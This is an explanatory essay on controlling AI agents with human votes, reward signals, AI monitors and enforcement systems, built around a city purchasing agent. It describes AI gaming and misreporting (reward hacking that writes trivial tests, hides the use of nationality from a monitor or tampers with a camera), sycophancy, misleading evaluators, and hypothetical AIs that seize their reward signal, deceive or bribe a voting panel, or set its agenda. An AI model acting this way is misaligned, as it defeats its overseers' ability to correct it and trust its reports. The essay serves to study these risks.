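# Keeping humans in control of AI by rewards, votes and AI monitors

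## What the proposal says and where it came from

A family of proposals would use rewards, votes and AI monitors to keep people in charge of capable AI systems. They mostly concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking many actions in sequence, such as running code or using websites. An agent may take thousands of steps before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked.

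The proposal has three parts. First, people judge what the AI does. They approve or refuse an action beforehand, or score it afterwards, and they vote when many people have a say. Second, because people cannot read everything, AI monitors check the rest. They read another AI's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flag what looks wrong. Third, AI police act on what the monitors find. These are AI systems with power over other AIs, for example to block, isolate or shut them down.

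Voting alone covers only the acts that somebody brings to a vote. Monitors cover many more, but they can only report what they find, and the money may be gone by the time a person reads the report. The proposal therefore adds police that can act. People are supposed to keep authority over the whole system by deciding what needs a vote, hearing the hard cases and keeping an off switch.

### A city's purchasing agent

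Suppose a city hands its purchasing to an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions a week. Departments send in requests, and the agent finds suppliers, asks for quotes, compares bids, drafts contracts, places orders and pays invoices. Most of its actions are routine, such as reminding a supplier or ordering printer paper. A few could do real harm, such as awarding a ten-year waste contract to a firm that cannot deliver, or paying an invoice into a bank account that a fraudster supplied.

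The council first decides what people must approve. Any contract above 500,000 dollars and any decision to bar a supplier go to a panel of nine, and the agent has to wait for the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a similar rule in a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), where his examples of consequential actions were a transaction of sufficiently high value and the firing of an employee. The panel also needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's votes or rankings into one decision. Five of the nine members can pass the waste contract under simple majority, whereas a unanimity rule lets any one member stop it.

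Approval can also come after the act, as a reward. In training by reward, a model attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward signal. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely and behaviour like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many attempts. If the panel scores each month's purchases and the developer trains the agent on those scores, the agent should gradually shift towards purchases that the panel scores well. Scoring a purchase does not undo it, however. The score is also based on what the panel saw, so if a bad contract looked good on paper, training strengthens whatever made it look good.

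The panel might vote on fifteen acts in a week, while an AI monitor reads all 10,000, including the emails, quotes and orders. The monitor may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they act or answer. The order log might show three orders of 49,000 dollars each to the same firm, in a city where anything over 50,000 must go to open tender. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether three departments happened to need the same thing or the agent split one purchase to avoid the tender. The chain of thought might settle this if it reflects what actually drove the action, but nobody can take that for granted.

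Two numbers describe how good a monitor is. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 20 of the week's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Of these roughly 218 flags, about eleven in every twelve are mistakes. This happens even when the monitor is working properly, because harmful actions are so rare that a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones. The usual way to sort the flags is escalation, which means passing a flagged case to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, such as a stronger AI model, and in the end to a person, here the city's purchasing officer.

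The AI police act when waiting for the officer would take too long. The city might authorise them to hold any payment to an account whose details changed that morning, and to suspend the agent's credentials if it tries to edit its own activity log. This power makes false positives more harmful, because a mistaken block can leave the city without road salt the night before a snowstorm, whereas a monitor's mistaken flag only wastes a reviewer's time. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, describe a real example in cars, where drivers complain that automatic emergency brakes give false alarms and make sudden stops that endanger the cars around them.

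### Oversight and control

Laws and technical standards often call for "human oversight" or "human control" of AI as though they were the same. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two terms, found the usage muddled, and proposed a distinction worth keeping.

They define control as action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. They draw on research on company boards, which defined control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance. It involves finding failures, repairing them where possible, and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. For example, a bank exercises control when it catches a fraudulent payment in real time, and oversight when it discovers the fraud after the payment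 has gone through but soon enough to reverse it.

In the purchasing example, the panel's permission for a large contract and a hold on a suspicious payment are both forms of control, while the monthly score is oversight. The monitor performs oversight if it reads yesterday's orders overnight, but it becomes part of a control if it sits in front of the payment system and something behind it can stop a transfer. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a factory line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can describe as an automated line with an overseer or as a single system that includes a person. They think the choice matters because it can affect how the firm manages the line, and they want firms to say plainly which method they use and how it meets its goal.

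They also observe that oversight meant to prevent harm requires control. A timely warning prevents nothing unless a person or system can act on it. This is the main argument for giving AIs police powers.

Control needs either limits that someone has set in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. Oversight needs the ability to detect failures and, where the aim is repair, failures that someone can still undo. The city can cancel an order for chairs, but demolition contracts need a check beforehand, even with a good review process, because the city can't undo the demolition of the wrong building.

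Having a person in the process does not guarantee meaningful oversight. When someone's whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, Manheim and Homewood see only a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. A panel of nine that approves forty contracts in ten minutes would fit that description, whatever its voting rule. They conclude that a developer has to make the case that its supervision (their word for oversight and control together) is sufficient for the particular risk, and that in some settings no existing method will be sufficient.

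Researchers also use "AI control" as the name of a field that studies safety measures meant to hold even if the AI is trying to defeat them. Manheim and Homewood class the field's red-teaming as oversight. In red-teaming, people stage attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

### Origins

No single author seems to have proposed the whole arrangement. It combines two lines of thought, one about AIs that check other AIs and one about AIs that must keep earning human approval.

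The phrase "guardian AI" comes from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and his father Amitai, a sociologist. In February 2016, the two called for "a second-order AI software that will police AI" in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*. Its duties would range from monitoring and auditing programs to shutting them down in extreme cases. They developed the idea that year in a law journal and a computing magazine. The University of Washington's computer science department summarised the magazine article in a notice on 25 August, *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016), which included the condition that humans keep "the ultimate say". The Etzionis' proposal included AI systems to monitor and police other AI, and a human off switch, but it did not include votes or a reward signal.

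Alexey Turchin used the term "AI Police" differently, for a worldwide surveillance system that would find and stop the people and laboratories building dangerous AI. His paper describing it, *Narrow AI Nanny*, is undated but cites material from as late as July 2018. It builds on Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" of 2012, and Turchin says outright that he is not recommending the plan. His police would act against human beings rather than against an AI, as in the purchasing example, which raises quite different objections.

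David Brin, a science-fiction writer, wanted AIs to compete and to report one another's cheating. He argued for this in a WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, which was out by 7 July 2023, when he told his blog's readers about it in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023). The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, written nearly twenty years after the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name, had already expressed the hope that a diversity of powerful minds would hold each other to account, and attributed that hope to Moravec.

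An early version of the approval idea appeared on an online forum by 9 May 2023, under the title *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* Someone asked whether a panel's regular votes could decide if an AGI receives reward or punishment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The questioner suspected that others had already considered and rejected the idea. In the talk that the FAR.AI website dates to 9 December 2023, Schulman proposed what he called a leash, a built-in requirement that an AI ask a human before any consequential action. He introduced it as a preliminary idea, "deeply flawed in its own ways".

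These sources are essays, a talk and a forum post. People with very different backgrounds arrived at overlapping ideas, which is some reason to take the ideas seriously, but none of the sources includes measurements of whether any part works.

They do share a worry about pace. Schulman expected AI-run companies to operate much faster than human-run ones, because AIs can think and decide faster. Etzioni and Etzioni thought human intelligence was unlikely to grow as fast as artificial intelligence, so people may have little choice but to use AI to check AI. Manheim and Homewood give examples of how human supervision fails. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for anyone to step in. Speed is also a problem with AI-written changes to complex software, and even the software's own developers often do not understand what a change will do.

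The purchasing agent could outgrow its overseers in the same ways. It may send out orders in seconds while the panel meets only on Tuesdays. The city may come to run 200 such agents, which at the same error rates would raise the number of weekly flags from 218 to 43,600. Or the agent may get so good at drafting contracts that neither the panel nor the monitor can spot a clause that will cost the city money in year six. The question for the votes, the monitors and the police is whether they still work when AIs are faster, more numerous or more capable than their overseers.

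## Human reward and approval as a means of control

The forum post about a voting panel and Schulman's talk about a leash both describe ways to make a capable AI depend on people's approval. The panel decides what the AI receives after it acts, while the leash limits what it may do. Both proposals are sketches, but they are detailed enough to follow step by step.

### The panel and the leash

*Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* describes a panel of people who meet every few days to judge an AGI. At each meeting, the AGI automatically receives a punishment of −1 unless a large majority of the panel votes to give it a reward of +1 instead. The post suggests requiring more than 90 per cent. Panellists commit beforehand to approving if and only if the AGI has done nothing horrible.

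The −1 is the default, so if the AGI kills the panellists or locks them out, nobody votes and it receives the −1. Sabotaging only the punishment would not help it much, because an AGI that disabled the −1 but could not produce the +1 would receive zero indefinitely, which is less than it gets by behaving well. Its designers are supposed to tell it all this, so that it knows what it would lose by attacking. They also have to give the two signals more weight than anything else the AGI might care about, but not so much that they cause "paralysis or fanaticism".

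Schulman proposes that an AI get a person's permission before consequential acts, and that a click on "Okay" not be enough. The person has to understand the reason for the action and its costs and benefits, so the AI may first have to teach some background and then set a quiz. Before signing the ten-year waste contract, for instance, the city's purchasing agent might have to explain how the price rises with tonnage and what the city owes if it leaves early, and then quiz the panel on both. Passing the quiz would show that the panel understood the explanation, but the agent could still have left something out.

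Schulman calls the word "leash" a slight misnomer because the model enforces it on itself. The leash therefore depends on the model's own judgement of what is consequential, unless the city also puts a lock on the payment system. He thought developers could start work on the leash straight away, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over credentials is useful against phishing. He expected heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. He worried most that regulators might come under pressure to stop AIs from doing work they should be able to do. He compared this with the New York subway, which still has conductors because, he said, their union lobbied for them.

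### How human ratings train a model

Developers already train language models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the user has only an implicit understanding of what the task is for. They proposed learning a reward function from the user and then optimising it.

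The usual procedure begins with comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The most common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

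$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

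In the last stage the language model writes answers and the reward model supplies the reward signal for training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{original model}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. A larger $\beta$ means more pressure towards high scores and less concern about drift.

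Companies combine several reward signals when they train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and explains that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Human judgement reaches the model indirectly, because people rate only a sample of answers and a reward model trained on those ratings scores the rest.

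### Does the AI want the reward?

In RLHF, the training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the model, and the rewards stop when training stops. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished model will pursue high scores. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (2014), writing that agents that maximised reported approval in test cases need not do so in general, just as humans don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness.

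The panel design needs an AI that cares about the panel's signals, because a threatened −1 deters only a system that knows about the punishment, expects it and acts to avoid it. In the forum thread, the questioner proposed making the signals a required input to the running AGI and making their value its primary goal, so that no further training would be needed. The thread contains no solution to the separate problem of how to give an AI that goal.

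*Reward button alignment* describes a way to control an AI that learns a model of the world, plans with it and estimates how good each situation is. The programmers connect the AI's reward function to a physical button on a wall. The essay predicts that such an AI will generally come to want people to press the button, much as a person or animal wants more of an addictive drug after trying it a few times. People can then offer a press in exchange for work. The argument depends on this architecture and a careful set-up, so it does not apply to every model trained on human ratings.

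Even a successful training recipe leaves it unclear exactly what goal the AI has learned. During training, the button press, the sight of it and the electrical signal it sends all occur together. A simple agent might settle for a video of the button being pressed. A cleverer one might trace the wire and send itself the signal, which researchers call wireheading. The same difficulty affects a more recent proposal from the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in which the AI learns mostly from measurements of the world while users' satisfaction keeps adjusting the reward function. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this plan won't work, citing specification gaming, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that only happened to match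 the reward during training.

The panel's −1 can therefore deter the AI only if the AI cares about reward, but an AI that cares about reward also has a motive to take control of the signal. If the AI does not care, developers could still use the panel's votes to retrain it afterwards.

### When seizing the signal pays

Suppose that the AI does want the panel's reward and tries to get as much of it as possible on average. Let $w$ be the probability that the panel wrongly withholds approval from an AI that has behaved well. Obeying then earns +1 with probability $1-w$ and −1 with probability $w$, an average of $1-2w$ a period. An attempt to seize the signal succeeds with probability $q$ and then pays $M$ a period, while failure pays −1. Seizing is the better bet when

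$$qM - (1-q) > 1-2w, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{2-2w}{M+1}.$$

With $w = 0.05$ and $M = 1$, the AI needs a chance of success above 95 per cent. If a captured signal is worth nine times as much as an honest one ($M = 9$), the required chance falls to 19 per cent.

When $M = 1$, the threshold is $1-w$, so the agent does better by seizing whenever that is more likely than good behaviour to get it the +1. A panel that wrongly withholds rewards therefore has less control over the agent. On the city's panel of nine, "more than 90 per cent" requires all nine members to approve. If each member wrongly refuses one time in fifty, independently of the others, the agent loses its deserved reward about 17 per cent of the time and the threshold drops to 83 per cent.

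Designers would want to keep $M$ at 1 by capping the signal. The cap has to cover timing as well as size, because an AI that can send itself +1 every day instead of every week has raised $M$ to 7, and then a 24 per cent chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile. Designers could also increase the penalty for a failed attack. With $M = 9$, raising the penalty from 1 to 19 moves the threshold from 19 to 71 per cent. But an AI facing a penalty that large has reason to avoid anything the panel might mistake for an attack, which is the paralysis the forum post warned about.

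The calculation assumes that the AI maximises average reward, that it gets one attempt with two possible results, and that failure leads to continued punishment. If people would instead switch the AI off, and the AI counts that as zero, the threshold for $M = 9$ falls to 10 per cent. Most importantly, the formula keeps $q$ fixed, whereas a real AI's chances could improve as it becomes more capable or learns more about the panel. An AI that is waiting for better odds behaves just like a loyal one until they arrive, so the panel could learn little from years of approved conduct about which kind it has.

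The replies in the forum thread are mostly attempts to lower $q$. One commenter expected an AGI to deceive people at least as well as the most skilled human manipulators, and to take actions that look good, or are good, but make later bad ones easier to carry out or hide. The questioner answered that the AI would need to win over almost the whole panel, which would make the attempt very risky. Panellists could meet in person and be interrogated to check that nobody had compromised them. These safeguards help against bribery. If the AI has an 80 per cent chance with each of ten panellists separately, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of winning over all ten. The safeguards help much less against a false report that all ten read, because whatever fools one panellist may well fool the rest.

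The questioner suggested protecting the reward signal with digital signatures, which the AI would have to check before counting a reward, and a record of how often it had used each one. A signature makes a reward hard to forge, but it doesn't help if the AI can threaten or deceive the person who holds the key. The questioner also suggested running the AI's code in encrypted form to stop it from rewriting itself to ignore the panel, but admitted that this did not seem very robust and might be too slow for anyone to adopt.

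The commenter also thought an AI might endure a period of punishment if it expected its aims to survive unchanged. One answer in the thread was to design the reward so that later gains can never make up for an earlier failure, though the questioner conceded this might make the AI useless. The questioner also wondered whether an AI that had gained control of its own reward would become less dangerous because it had achieved its goal. It might not, because it would still need to survive and gather resources to keep the reward coming.

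The arrangement is meant to last indefinitely, so the panel also needs successors. The post calls for a selection method that keeps the AI and its representatives off the panel, and suggests that sitting members might choose their successors. That would tend to keep the panel as it is, whether it is sound or captured.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Much of the danger in the panel design comes from the AI's interest in future rewards, since an agent that wants next year's approval has a reason to influence next year's panel. Christiano's essay describes an agent, Arthur, that lacks this interest. Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions himself, so he can oversee many such agents at once, and Arthur's estimates can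 assume that Hugh has hours to think, assistants and powerful computers.

Arthur chooses each action for the rating that action will get, so he has no reason to take a poorly rated step now to get better ratings later. The drawback is that he acts only on plans that look good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he could see better ones.

Christiano expected such an agent to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, the agent would behave lazily too, and Hugh would probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the mistake. But Hugh's ratings have to penalise dangerous mistakes heavily and needless caution only a little. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives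 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be best. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for an unnecessary detour and 0 for a collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

One objection to training an AI on human approval is that it only teaches the AI to appear to do what its operator wants. In response, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes training the AI to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for, thoroughly auditing a random sample of those explanations, and punishing any that seem subversive. This could work as long as the auditor can understand the explanations and recognise subversive ones.

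Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It addresses reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps, none of them enough on its own. Suppose the city's purchasing agent writes a tender in January that only one firm can meet, and in March the panel gives a high score to the contract that results. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of the March score back to the January tender and makes such tenders more likely. In symbols, it trains the agent to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

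$$r(s,a) + \text{expected future rewards}.$$

MONA removes the future rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The January tender's reward would depend on what the reviewers thought of it in January. The March score would not affect that reward, so training would not favour a tender whose only merit was to set up an easy win later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step is useful.

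The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, using the same rewards for both. In a programming task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that they were trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA wrote better code despite earning lower rewards.

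In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. Ordinary training produced models that used nationality without triggering the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications, which sharply reduced the models' performance. The same change did not affect models trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

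The third setting was a toy grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while being monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to interfere with the camera and score twice, but with MONA it did not. Lengthening the agent's planning horizon made this hack more likely. Adding noise to the overseer's forecasts made the intended behaviour less consistent, but at some horizons the agent still did the task well without hacking.

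The results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried an approval score based on outcomes. A frozen copy of a model finished the task, its result became the score for the earlier step, and reward hacking came back. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems good without waiting to see how it turns out. Relying on a better predictor for the forecast is also risky. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

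MONA does not address single acts that look good but aren't, such as a flattering answer, and the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever rates the current step. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough that none could do unacceptable harm, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. The method also gives up good strategies that people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder. In 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for AIs whose reward hacks people could no longer detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of the day.

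A practical version also has to work without a perfect overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid and replaced the exact approval scores with learned ones. In the published data, ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking, while MONA with exact approval had none and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. In Heath's version, two classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the reward was the first minus the second. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributed this to too little training, since the pilot runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. If so, the absence of hacking is weak evidence, because an agent that has hardly learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

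### When ratings become the target

Step-by-step approval does not protect against flattery, because a flattering answer is a single step that people like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

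The checks before release also relied heavily on approval. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user figures look good.

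Shapira and colleagues worked out how training turns a modest bias in ratings into a larger one in behaviour. With the objective given earlier, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, and the reward model gives agreement one point more than correction. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 40 per cent of the time. Increasing the pressure to score well to $\beta = 2$ raises this to 65 per cent, even though the raters' preference is unchanged.

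To see how common such a bias is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Stronger optimisation against human ratings therefore helps where truthful answers are rated higher, which was the case for most prompts in this test.

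They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can support a view merely through what it includes. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, a city would do better not to let the department that requested a purchase score it.

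Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. A more worrying possibility is that training on approval makes wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. Human evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose in all three set-ups:

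| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The researchers concluded that the problem was the approximate reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

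These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found from the code that the question-answering model had usually seen only the beginning of the passage. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the passage at all, so it could score little except how persuasive an argument sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

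Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics do not dispute the general risk, and they point out that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has already had this effect in real products.

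The correction is also relevant to how a panel should work. The reward favoured correct answers once the reward model could check them against the source passage. If the city's panel scores contracts from the purchasing agent's own summaries, it can't check those summaries against the contracts, just as a reward model that never saw the passage couldn't check the answers.

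## Combining many people's votes

Even a panel that reads the full contract has to combine nine opinions into one decision, and somebody has to choose what goes to a vote. The panel can vote on single acts, such as the waste contract, or on general rules for the purchasing agent. Residents can also vote for the panel's members.

### What people can vote on

Voting on a single act is the most direct method, because members know exactly what they are approving, but it also takes the most time. If the nine members spent three minutes on each of the agent's 10,000 weekly actions, each of them would need 500 hours a week. Voting on fifteen acts, at twenty minutes each, would take each member five hours. Asking everyone in a city takes far more time in total. If 300,000 adults each spent ten minutes on one contract, they would spend 50,000 hours between them.

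One vote on a rule can cover thousands of actions, but the members have to imagine those cases in advance, and a person or a program still has to apply the rule. A rule against splitting orders, for example, doesn't settle which orders count as split. Even so, rules may be the only practical option for most of what an AI does. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider complex voting procedures usually infeasible while a system is running, so they want people to agree on principles beforehand.

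Electing representatives takes little of the public's time, and the representatives can study the contracts properly. But voters have to guess how a candidate will decide questions that nobody has asked yet. An AI trying to influence decisions would also have only nine people to target instead of 300,000.

### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, bid for the waste contract, and the panel splits into three groups of three:

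| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who care most about local jobs | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Three who care most about price | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
| Three who care most about recycling | Cedar | Alder | Birch |

Six members prefer Alder to Birch, six prefer Birch to Cedar, and six prefer Cedar to Alder. Whichever firm the panel picks, two thirds of its members would prefer the same other firm. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent.

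The order of voting then decides the result. If the panel first compares two bids and then puts the winner against the third, the bid left out of the first vote always wins. A purchasing agent that drafts the agenda could therefore pick the winner without changing anyone's mind.

Other aggregation rules can avoid the circle, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that they all have other drawbacks. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It sets two conditions for these rules. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must do the same. The group's order of any two options must also depend only on how voters rank those two, so Cedar's presence can't affect whether Alder is above Birch. Arrow showed that, with a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet these requirements make one voter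 a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

The theorem doesn't rule out fair votes between two options, where simple majority works well. It also doesn't apply when people's preferences are limited in certain ways. Suppose the choice is between contracts of two, five and ten years, and each member likes a length less the further it is from their favourite. Majority preferences then don't form a cycle, and the middle member's favourite beats every other length. Rules that use ratings instead of rankings also fall outside the theorem, although they give people a reason to exaggerate. A city may also decide to give up one of Arrow's conditions. Developers who train models on human ratings have in effect already done so, perhaps without intending to.

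### How preference training counts votes

In a Borda count with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training ranks options the same way. They were studying hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example, because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single score to each answer.

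They define an option's Borda count as the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of options equally often. Real training data satisfy neither assumption, so actual reward models may depart from the Borda ranking.

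The Borda count can produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose five of the nine members rank the bids Alder, Birch, Cedar, and the other four rank them Birch, Cedar, Alder. Alder wins under majority rule because it beats each rival by five votes to four. But Birch wins the Borda count with 13 points, against 10 for Alder and 4 for Cedar, because nobody puts it last. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all these comparisons would score Birch about half a point above Alder. It would predict that 62 per cent of members prefer Birch to Alder, when only 44 per cent do.

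Birch, which many people would call a sensible compromise, wins only because Cedar also bid. Without Cedar's bid, Alder would have won by five votes to four. The Borda count breaks Arrow's second condition because its result can depend on a losing option in this way. In training, this dependence gives influence to whoever chooses which answers the raters compare.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Alder's five supporters could pretend to like Birch least. Alder would then win with 10 points, ahead of Cedar with 9 and Birch with 8. If Birch's four supporters expected this, they could put Cedar first to keep Alder out. Cedar would then win with 13 points, even though all nine members prefer Birch to Cedar.

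Neither a Borda count nor a majority vote measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority have slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college. Averaging everyone's benefit would favour mentioning the grant, but the researchers proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. They warn that giving in to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

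Their suggested remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, which keeps the disagreement visible. They tried it on ratings from people who had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. In one version, the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 77 per cent or more on either kind alone, so the model had detected the conflict. Developers can then have a model avoid answers that some raters would score very badly. In a test with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time, but was about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

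### Votes at each stage of development

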